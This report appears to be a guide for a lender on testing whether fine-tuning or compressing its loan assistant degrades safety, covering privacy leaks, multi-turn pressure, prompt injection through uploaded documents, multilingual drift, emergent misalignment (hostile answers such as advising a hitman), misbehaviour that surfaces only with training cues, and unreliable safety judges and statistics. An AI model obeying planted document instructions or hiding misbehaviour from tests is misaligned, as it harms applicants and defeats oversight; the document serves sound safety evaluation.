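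*Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 models sometimes increased and sometimes reduced leakage of data given during a conversation. The chat models leaked more when the prompt included examples of an assistant giving out personal details, because they tended to copy the pattern.

To test for memorisation, the lender can take a sample of its training files, give the fine-tuned model the applicant's name and the first few lines from each file, and ask for the rest. It should run the same prompts on the original model, which never saw the files. Some details are easy to guess, so only those that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original gets wrong suggest memorisation. To test for leaks within a conversation, the lender can enter an invented applicant's details and then ask about another applicant.

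Software can help search the answers for personal data. OpenAI (2026) reports that its Privacy Filter, a model that marks personal data in text, found 98% of the personal data in a public test set, and 94% of what it marked was correct. On a set of passwords and access keys, it found 96.5%, but only 74.7% of what it marked was correct. The filter can't tell a real applicant from an invented one, so the lender also needs to search the answers for names and account numbers from its own files.

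### Long conversations and tools

Most of the tests described so far consist of one request and one answer. Seth and colleagues list manipulation over several turns as a threat they didn't test. Ferrara ran a milder test, in which a user asks for advice, then for something more concrete, then for a summary. Across 719 such conversations, stereotyping in the compressed models changed by almost the same amount as in the original. That is reassuring about ordinary follow-up questions, but the test didn't include a user who keeps pushing after a refusal. The lender should script conversations in which a loan officer rephrases a declined request, gives a plausible reason and then claims a manager's approval.

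An assistant with tools can do more harm because it can act as well as write. An applicant could hide an instruction in an uploaded document, such as "mark this income as verified". Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and Seth and colleagues didn't test it either. AgentDojo does, but its success rates depend on the tools in its simulated workplace. The lender should build a copy of its own system with invented customers, plant instructions in the documents, and check the logs to see what the assistant did. Checking the assistant's reply isn't enough, since it could decline an instruction after carrying it out.

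### Other languages

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covers 357 models, nearly all fine-tuned versions of six small original models. The researchers trained each original model on 1,000 harmless examples in one of nine languages. They then gave the fine-tuned models 440 harmful requests in English and in the training language.

The largest increases in compliance with harmful requests often didn't show up in English. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. An English test would probably have missed this, because training the same model in other languages generally made it comply less in English. In about two-thirds of the study's comparisons, compliance rose more in the training language than English training and testing would have suggested.

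The size of the effect depended on the training settings. Training in Portuguese raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance with the Portuguese requests from 17.7% to 42.5% with cautious settings and to 60.3% with stronger ones. Some of the increase may come from the models getting better at the language, since they usually complied less outside English originally. Qwen3-0.6B mostly became less compliant, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it may have become worse at answering requests in general.

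This evidence doesn't quite match the lender's situation. The study tested each model only in English and in its training language, so it doesn't show how training on English loan files would affect answers in Spanish. Its main experiments also used models with no more than four billion weights. The lender needs to test each language its users write in, ideally with fair-lending prompts written by native speakers. Translations of standard requests are a reasonable start, but they won't cover local lending rules or the ways people hint at someone's ethnicity or religion.

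### Problems outside the trained domain

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in many other areas. When a lender trains a model on loan files, the model's answers on other subjects may therefore change too.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. It advised a user who was fed up with her husband to hire a hitman, and said that AI should enslave humans. The rate of such answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

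The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal test could miss the problem. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content.

One proposed mechanism is that the training strengthens a harmful "persona" already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the activations associated with this behaviour. Removing them throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to an untouched model also produced the bad behaviour. This is strong evidence for the mechanism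 in the model tested, but researchers still disagree about the general explanation.

### How worried should a lender be?

Ordinary loan files are different from deliberately insecure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause broad misbehaviour. For 12 of those datasets, they also trained on the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost none. The lender's risk therefore depends on the quality of the decisions in its files. Some past decisions may have been careless or discriminatory, and fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate those too.

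*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model toward honesty then raised its MASK score to 79.4%, well above the original model's, but 24.2% of its answers on the misalignment test were still misaligned. Checking only honesty, the behaviour the defence targeted, would have missed this remaining misalignment.

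*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. This is somewhat reassuring for a lender whose model has eight billion weights, but the Llama result shows that smaller models can also develop it. The kind of training data probably matters too.

The evidence on stopping training early is mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, and that stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues tracked a Qwen coding model and concluded that stopping early wouldn't work, because misalignment began to appear while the model was still learning the task. Stopping early could also end training before safety has recovered from an early decline. The lender should test both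 refusals and broader behaviour at each checkpoint it might ship.

### Testing beyond lending

To look for this kind of damage, the lender has to ask questions unrelated to loans. Many studies use only a few, and the original set has eight. Using so few is risky because the effect varies a lot from question to question, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

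EMERGE scores each behaviour separately because models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways. A lender, for example, would care much more about a rise in discrimination than about an equal rise in abusive language. EMERGE counts refusing a dangerous request as a success, but it leaves refusals of factual questions out of the hallucination rate because they give the judge no claim to check. The benchmark doesn't test long conversations or tool use, and none of it is specific to lending.

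The format of a question can also affect whether misalignment appears. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when a question resembled the training data, and some models that had looked normal in ordinary chat gave misaligned answers when asked to reply in a code format. The lender should therefore ask the assistant each unrelated question twice, once as plain chat and once in the layout of the lender's loan files.

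Some apparent fixes only hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which treated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from their training. The lender's test prompts should include such cues, which could be its standard system prompt, a form heading or a phrase that appears in every loan file.

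## Can the scores be trusted?

Each of these tests ends with a judge sorting the answers into harmful and harmless, or into refusals and everything else. The judge's mistakes can make a safe model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. If the judge makes more mistakes on the modified model's answers than on the original's, the results can show a safety drift that never happened, so the lender has to test its judge as well as its model.

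### Four kinds of judge

Suppose a user asks the lender's assistant how to forge a payslip, and it replies that this would be fraud and that lenders check payslips with employers. Most people would call that a refusal. Keyword matching, the simplest kind of judge, would count it as a failure because it contains no typical refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". But it would pass a reply that began "I'm sorry you're short of money" and then explained how to forge the payslip.

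A trained classifier's definition of failure comes from whoever labelled its training examples. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a collection of harmful requests, includes a classifier that marks an answer as a failure if it directly helps with the request. Llama Guard 3, which testers often use as a judge as well as a filter, checks for a fixed list of hazards. A general language model follows written instructions, so the tester can define failure however they like. People can follow the same instructions and also notice cases the instructions don't cover, but they are slow.

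| Judge | What it counts as a failure | Where it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | An answer with no listed refusal phrase | Indirect refusals, and apologies followed by help |
| Trained classifier | Answers like those labelled as failures in its training data | Answers unlike its training data |
| General model with instructions | Whatever the instructions define | Borderline answers and specialist advice |
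| People | Whatever the guidelines define, as each reader understands them | Borderline answers |

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares three automated judges on the same 200 answers from 32 models. Human readers had counted 94 refusals among the answers. The published scores let us calculate the refusal rate each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Refusals found, out of 94 | Other answers mistaken for refusals, out of 106 | Refusal rate reported |
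|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 0 | 47.0% |
| Keyword matching | 53 | 4 | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 84 | 2 | 43.0% |
| SORRY-Bench's trained classifier | 87 | 13 | 50.0% |

Keyword matching missed 41 refusals, mostly indirect ones. In Kadadekar's compression study, the keyword count and the judge model's count differed by 65 percentage points for one version of Mistral-7B. Keyword matching is particularly unsuitable for comparing a model before and after modification, because a fall in the count may partly reflect a change in how the model words its refusals. It works no better for detecting harmful content. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a keyword detector labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

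Researchers often report agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the answers in *SORRY-Bench*, keyword matching scored 0.37 and the guard model Llama Guard 2 scored 0.41, while a small classifier with 110 million weights scored 0.75 after training on people's labels. Its training included labelled answers to every request in the collection, so it would probably do worse on the lender's requests.

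Llama Guard 2 scored low partly because people labelled whether the model had complied, while the guard checks for harm. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* by Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) describes a check in which people labelled harm instead, and the same guard agreed with them on 84.5% of answers, a kappa of roughly 0.7. A judge's published accuracy is therefore useful to a lender only if the lender defines "failure" as the labellers did.

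*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that general models are poor judges of advice in regulated areas such as finance, the lender's own field, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. It measured how consistent the judges were without checking them against human labels, so this is only indirect evidence about their accuracy.

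Medical evidence is more encouraging. In *TAF-MED* (2026), GPT-4o matched the agreed labels of two physicians on 94.3% of 1,200 answers. It did much worse on "leaky" answers, a category between safe and unsafe, with an F1 of 0.58, against 0.98 for safe answers and 0.95 for unsafe ones. The physicians found that category hard too, and 69 of their 94 initial disagreements involved it.

A judge model can also fail to judge some answers. In *MUSE* (2026), a content policy blocked 30 of the 170 answers sent to GPT-5.2 for judging. People read all 30 and found only refusals and non-answers. Dropping them would have made the tested models look more harmful than they were.

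### When fine-tuning changes the form of the answers

Vishnubhotla and colleagues drew their 1,840 harmful questions from four sets and used SORRY-Bench's classifier as a second judge alongside Llama Guard 3. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the models usually complied more often than they gave harmful answers, since some answers were harmless. The two rates moved together more closely in the larger models. In Llama-3.2-1B they often moved in opposite directions: between the first epoch and the fifth, harmful answers fell while compliance rose. Two teams using different judges could have disagreed about whether the extra training had made that model safer.

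A more basic problem was that Llama Guard often labelled single-letter answers unsafe, which also distorted the SafeLoRA comparison. By its count, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on multiple-choice science questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard was counting a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

The lender could easily run into this. Its assistant learned from loan files to answer with a decision, so it might respond "Approved" to a request for help hiding a debt. A person would see that the answer was a mistake, but an automated judge might count it as harmful compliance.

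*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge to treat incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. This prevents the false alarms, but a model that produced only gibberish would then get a perfect safety score. It seems better to put incoherent answers in a separate category and report its size next to the harmful-compliance rate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers, which would reveal incoherence without a human reader. They also suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the fine-tuning task.

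Even with a single judge, the choice of questions can reverse a conclusion. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked much safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. Both results could be right, since the sets contain different kinds of request. BeaverTails-Intent is also imperfectly labelled, because GPT-4o picked out its "harmful" questions and people agreed with 78 of 100 of its classifications. The lender should report each set separately.

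### Judges at their worst

The most worrying evidence on judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with four published attack methods. A classifier called StrongREJECT flagged answers as harmful. People then rated the flagged answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful.

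The paper gives two totals for the human labels, 6,642 and 6,442. The larger is correct, since the research team labelled 2,370 answers and hired labellers did 4,272. The counts of harmful answers (1,437) and harmless answers (5,205) add up to the same total. The paper also attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. Only 22% of the answers were harmful, so people rejected 78% of StrongREJECT's flags.

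The researchers next tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 of these answers. Half of the answers were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was only slightly better than that, and it varied with the model, the attack and the topic of the request. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing a judge's threshold didn't help much. Average accuracy reached only 70% even on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge.

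These figures don't measure accuracy over all of a model's answers, because people labelled only the ones that StrongREJECT had flagged. Attacks mostly fail, and most of the unflagged answers were probably plain refusals that any judge would label correctly. If a model gave 1,000 answers and 900 were plain refusals, a judge that guessed on the other 100 would still be right about 95% of the time. Without labels for the unflagged answers, the study also can't show how many harmful ones StrongREJECT missed. Most of the answers came from deliberate attacks, which can produce garbled text that a loan officer's question wouldn't.

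But the difficult answers largely determine the harmful-compliance rate. In the example, the judge is 95% accurate overall, yet it does no better than guessing on the only 100 answers that could be harmful.

Repeated attempts make the judge's false alarms a bigger problem. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but after correction for false alarms it was the least successful. The lender would see the same effect on a smaller scale if it asked each question 20 times and counted a failure whenever the judge flagged any answer. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, independently each time, a perfectly safe model would fail about 64% of the questions.

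### Why agreement between judges isn't accuracy

Two AI judges agreed on 89.9% of answers in Kadadekar's study, which doesn't necessarily contradict the near-chance results of the coin-flip study, because the two studies measured different things. Kadadekar compared judges with each other on a broad set of answers, many of them easy, while the coin-flip study compared judges with people on answers that were hard because of how they were selected.

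The two judges disagreed on 10.1% of answers. Each answer had only two possible labels, so one judge was wrong every time they disagreed, and their average error rate was at least 5%. It could be much higher, because the 10.1% doesn't include answers that both judges got wrong.

Judges do make the same mistakes, and a majority vote among several models can't fix errors that they share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When all the other judges had mislabelled an answer, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. Kadadekar acknowledges the risk of shared errors, especially for harmful answers surrounded by disclaimers, and suggests having people check the cases where the judges disagreed.

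A second judge is still worth running because it would catch a fault that only the first one has, and disagreements between the two would help identify answers that a person should read. In Kadadekar's data, agreement was 91.1% for refusals but only 73.8% for a truthfulness quiz, so small changes on the quiz are less reliable. The largest losses of refusals, at over 50 points, would be hard to explain by judge error alone.

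### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If the lender knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the score. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless answers it leaves alone. The flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

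Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 8% of the original model's answers as harmful. The true rate of harmful answers is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03/0.85, which is about 3.5%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 35 are harmful, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 965 harmless ones, so most of its flags are wrong.

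Suppose fine-tuning changes the assistant's style without making it more harmful, and the unfamiliar style lowers the judge's specificity to 0.90. The true rate is still 3.5%, but the judge now flags 96 harmless answers instead of 48, which raises the observed rate to about 12.8%. The lender would see the measured rate of harmful compliance rise by more than half and start looking for a fault in its training data.

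In practice, a judge's errors can fall mainly on one side of a comparison. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared office assistants with and without a memory of earlier tasks, and had people check the judge on 855 pairs of answers. The judge wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe answers from the assistants with memory (16.5%) and 35 of 772 from those without (4.5%). About half of its errors came from treating normal office procedure as a violation. In others, it flagged the assistant for revealing information that didn't appear in the answer. The overall agreement between the judge and the human checkers, about 91%, doesn't show this imbalance.

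Rewording the requests can affect a judge's labels too. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language test, compares seven judges' labels with reference labels that experts had partly checked. After the researchers reworded the requests, the judges disagreed with the reference labels more often in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and risk category.

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the answers being scored as on the answers used to measure them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail when a tester measures the error rates once and uses them for two models. Its example is exam marking rather than safety. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 on biology questions, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one set of error rates widened that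 false gap to 33 points. A different method, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

When harm is rare, the correction is also very sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the specificity in the lender's example were 0.97 instead of 0.95, the same observed 8% would mean a true rate of 5.7%. If it were 0.93, the true rate would be 1.2%. At 0.90, the formula gives a negative number, a sign that the error rates don't fit the answers. The lender would need a lot of human labels to estimate specificity that precisely.

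Those labels might be more useful for measuring harm directly. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of using a fixed number of human labels, either to calibrate a judge or to estimate the rate from a random sample of answers. By their formula, the judge in the example gives a steadier estimate than human labelling alone only if the true rate is above about 8%. None of the seven judges they tried on a set of chatbot comparisons beat human labelling alone, though a judge did on an easier task.

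### Checking by hand

A workable compromise is to let the automated judge sort all the answers and have people check samples from both piles, separately for the original and the modified model. Reading only the flagged answers would reveal false alarms but no missed harm. The true rate for each model is then

flagged share × share of flagged answers that are harmful + unflagged share × share of unflagged answers that are harmful

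In the example above, with 1,000 answers from each model, the readers might check every flagged answer and a random 100 of the rest.

| Invented figures | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge flagged | 80 | 128 |
| Harmful ones among them, according to readers | 32 | 32 |
| Harmful ones among 100 unflagged answers | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated true rate | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The apparent rise from 8% to 12.8% has disappeared. Some of the unflagged answers may still be harmful, since a sample of 100 could easily miss three or four harmful answers in 900. Finding even one in the sample would add about 0.9 points to the estimate. Each reader has 408 answers to read, which takes about three and a half hours at half a minute each.

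Kumar and colleagues ran such a check well. They took 100 answers that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe, spread across models, test sets and versions. Two of the researchers labelled every answer without knowing the model, the version or the judge's verdict, then settled their disagreements. GPT-4o-mini matched the final labels on 93% of answers and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%, so a newer and more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge.

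Of the 14 errors, 13 were harmful answers among the 100 that the judge had called safe. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their published rates are mild underestimates, but the gap could be larger. If 13% of the answers judged safe were also harmful for a model with 8% of its answers flagged, its true rate would be about 20%, and the judge would be catching only 40% of the harmful answers. The missed answers may have come mainly from the versions with no safety training, in which case the effect on the others would be small, but the published totals don't show which versions they came from. As *MUSE* also points out, a sample chosen by the judge's labels doesn't represent the whole set of answers, so the lender has to weight the results, as the formula above does.

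Readers need a written definition of harm, with examples of borderline answers, before they start scoring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted even poor instructions for a crime as harmful if the model was trying to help. A lender might care more about whether the advice would work. At least one reader should know lending law, because discriminatory reasoning can look like ordinary caution to anyone else.

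Two people should label at least part of the sample independently. In *MUSE*, the kappa between human readers on one of the main distinctions was only 0.56, while the kappa between the judge and the human labels was 0.61. When people disagree that much, the definition probably needs revising, and replacing the judge won't help.

A reader who expects the modified model to be worse may judge its borderline answers more harshly, so the model's identity should be hidden. This won't always work, since a fine-tuned model's style can reveal which model it is, but it takes almost no effort. In the small team described earlier, someone should shuffle the three versions' answers together and remove the model names before one person reads all 900. That team doesn't need an automated judge or a correction formula.

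## How many tests are enough?

Suppose the lender puts 200 harmful requests to its finished assistant, has people read every answer, and finds that 20 are harmful. That is 10%, which is the lender's limit. Another 200 requests of the same kind would probably give a different figure, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. Testing more requests of the same kind would narrow that range, but repeating the same 200 might not.

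### Four reasons a score can change

| What varies | What to repeat | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of prompts | The test, with more and different prompts | Always |
| Random sampling of answers | The same prompts, several times each | When the live assistant samples its answers |
| The random seed in training | The fine-tuning run, with new seeds | When judging a defence or planning to retrain |
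| Serving software and hardware | The same test on the live server under normal load | Mostly for borderline requests |

Prompts and repeated answers are easy to confuse because both produce more data. With n prompts and k answers to each, the typical chance error in the measured rate (its standard error) is

standard error = √(V/n + W/(n × k))

where V is how much the prompts differ in their chance of getting a harmful answer, and W is the average randomness within a single prompt. Repeats shrink only the W term.

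Suppose the assistant always refuses 90% of the prompts and answers the other 10% harmfully half the time, so the true rate of harmful answers is 5%. Asking 200 prompts once each gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. Asking each of them ten times lowers it only to 1.1 points, while asking 2,000 different prompts once each, which takes the same number of answers, lowers it to 0.5.

The judge also makes errors, and adding more test prompts doesn't average out the consistent ones. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small in safety and ideology applications once the calculation allowed for the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt.

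### The same prompt, asked again

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, 20 times each. The runs covered four settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. A judge sorted the answers into refusal, partial help and full help. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got answers in more than one category. Counting partial help as refusal cut the average share from 24.9% to 11.4%, so much of the variation was between refusal and partial help. Answers varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm.

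Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt because, for the model examined, the majority verdict from three answers matched the majority verdict from all 20 on about 95% of prompts. But a majority verdict can hide the failures the lender is looking for, because a request that the assistant fulfils once in five attempts would count as refused.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave four models about 225 prompts up to 100 times each. With three answers per prompt, 81.7% of model-prompt pairs showed no failures. Longer runs exposed occasional failures on prompts that had looked safe, and differences of up to a factor of two between models with similar scores on the short test. Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure rate rose with more repeats, which is odd because averaging more independent answers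 should make an estimate steadier without raising it. More repeats should instead raise the number of prompts that have failed at least once.

A lender that wants an overall rate should put most of its effort into testing new prompts. Repeating a prompt is worthwhile for the most serious requests, where the lender needs to know whether the model refuses every time.

### Retraining with a different seed

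Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the model after every epoch on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the gap reflects chance in both training and sampling, but with sampling alone, the highest and lowest of five runs would typically differ by less than 5 points.

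Scores also varied between runs of the test on the same model, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned model's response to a request for an insult aimed at Asian students was a reprimand the first time and a racist tirade the next. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 increased average compliance in the fine-tuned Llama models and made no clear difference to the Mistral ones. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one Llama run could have concluded the opposite.

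Every combination still ended up less safe than its original, so chance changed the size of the drift and left its direction alone.

If the lender has already chosen a checkpoint, it can test how safe that checkpoint is without retraining. It needs training runs with extra seeds if it wants to judge a defence, as the re-tests of RepNoise and TAR showed, or if it plans to retrain every few months and wants to know what to expect.

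### Different software, different answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of additions, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, an answer can therefore depend on which other requests reach the server at the same time. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the sampling.

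*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these differences matter mainly for words that the model gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. They probably won't change a firm refusal, but they might change a borderline one.

Batch size seems to have a small effect on refusals. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) changed the batch size for three small models, and 0.51% of safety labels changed by an automated count. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automated rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. When Kadadekar re-ran 55 suspect cases, 22 changed again in standard vLLM, and none did with a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch.

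*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that an unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Ordinary sampling could explain much of that variation, but the variation is still a good reason to run the original and modified models on the same server.

### Do compression and temperature make each other worse?

A lender that compresses its model and raises the temperature might fear that the two changes together do more damage than either alone would suggest. Prasad and Pal (2026) tested this in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, using nine models at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. They collected about 322,000 answers from 161 configurations and had six models judge them.

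If compression alone added 4 points of harmful compliance and temperature alone added 3, the two together would add 7 points if their effects simply summed. Prasad and Pal's interaction index, which is negative when the combined damage is smaller than that kind of sum, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. From this they conclude that the two changes don't systematically compound.

4-bit quantization left harmful compliance the same or lower in seven of the nine models. It rose clearly in SmolLM3-3B, initially the weakest model, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mainly affected consistency. At a temperature of 1, up to 53.0% of a vulnerable model's decisions were unstable, even when its average compliance rate changed only modestly.

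Xu and colleagues found something similar with a compressed cache. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 with three seeds changed the share of lost refusals by less than 5 points in all four models they tested. A test at temperature zero may therefore estimate the average fairly well but miss how often a second attempt succeeds. The interaction between temperature and compression was slightly positive in some configurations, so the final test should still use the deployment settings.

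### What zero failures shows

Suppose the assistant gives no harmful answers to 300 independent requests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 0.99%, so the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For zero failures in n requests, this bound is approximately 3/n.

| Harmful answers found | Upper bound, 100 requests | Upper bound, 300 requests | Upper bound, 1,000 requests |
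|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the lender would need about 3,000 requests without a single failure.

The bound also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it catches only 70% of them, zero flags in 300 answers gives a bound of about 1.4%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets out a formal test that adjusts the pass mark using the judge's estimated error rates.

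A low rate can still produce failures through repeated use. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

In the earlier filter example, the lender received 100 harmful requests among 100,000. Even 300 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 63%.

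An average success rate of 2% could mean that each attempt at any request has an independent 2% chance of success, so a user who keeps resending one request will probably succeed. It could also mean that 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so resending achieves nothing. Larsen's results fall somewhere between these cases. Among the 454 combinations of model and prompt that produced full help at least once, the median expected number of attempts before success was two.

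### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

The lender also wants to know whether modification made its model less safe. It gives the original and modified models the same 200 harmful requests, and the outcome changes for 12 of them (6%). The modified model gives harmful answers to eight requests that the original declined, and declines four that the original answered harmfully. The rate of harmful compliance therefore rises by 2 percentage points.

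*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired comparisons like this. The test uses only the prompts whose results changed, because the others don't show which version is better. If the modification had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses produce at least eight heads about 19% of the time, so the rise isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

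The data don't establish that safety was preserved, because they are also compatible with a rise of nearly 5 points. Smaller tests are less likely to show a significant difference, and a test with five prompts would almost never show one.

This mistake is common in claims about compressed models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) likewise argues that such comparisons routinely use too few test items. Matching scores can also hide a lot of change. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected, both versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. (These are tests of ability, but the same cancellation can happen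 with refusals.)

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) found that four models solved puzzles significantly better in one language than in another, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin the researchers had allowed.

### A non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the modified model is worse by at least some margin m, and passes the model only if the data make that implausible. The lender chooses m before testing, gives both versions the same n prompts, and calculates

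d = (newly harmful − newly safe) / n

upper limit = d + 1.645 × √((c − d²)/n)

where c is the share of prompts that changed outcome in either direction. The model passes if the upper limit is below m. In the example above, the upper limit is 4.8 points, so the model fails with a margin of 2.

The number of prompts needed is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × c / m²

The 1.645 sets a one-sided 5% level, so a model worse by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 sets 80% power, so a model with no real change has an 80% chance of passing. With 6% of prompts changing outcome and a margin of 2 points, n is 6.18 × 0.06/0.0004, or about 930.

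| Prompts changing outcome | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,850 | 460 | 210 |
| 6% | 3,710 | 930 | 410 |
| 12% | 7,420 | 1,850 | 820 |

The pass mark is strict. If the answers to 56 of the 930 prompts change between safe and harmful, the model passes with 31 newly harmful answers and 25 newly safe ones, but fails with 32 and 24. If the model really is 1 point worse, the lender needs about 3,700 prompts to give it the same chance of passing that a model that is no worse would have with 930.

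Singh uses this formula for a two-sided equivalence test, which also has to rule out a large improvement. The resulting sample size gives that test only about 60% power when the models are truly equal, but the formula fits the lender's one-sided question.

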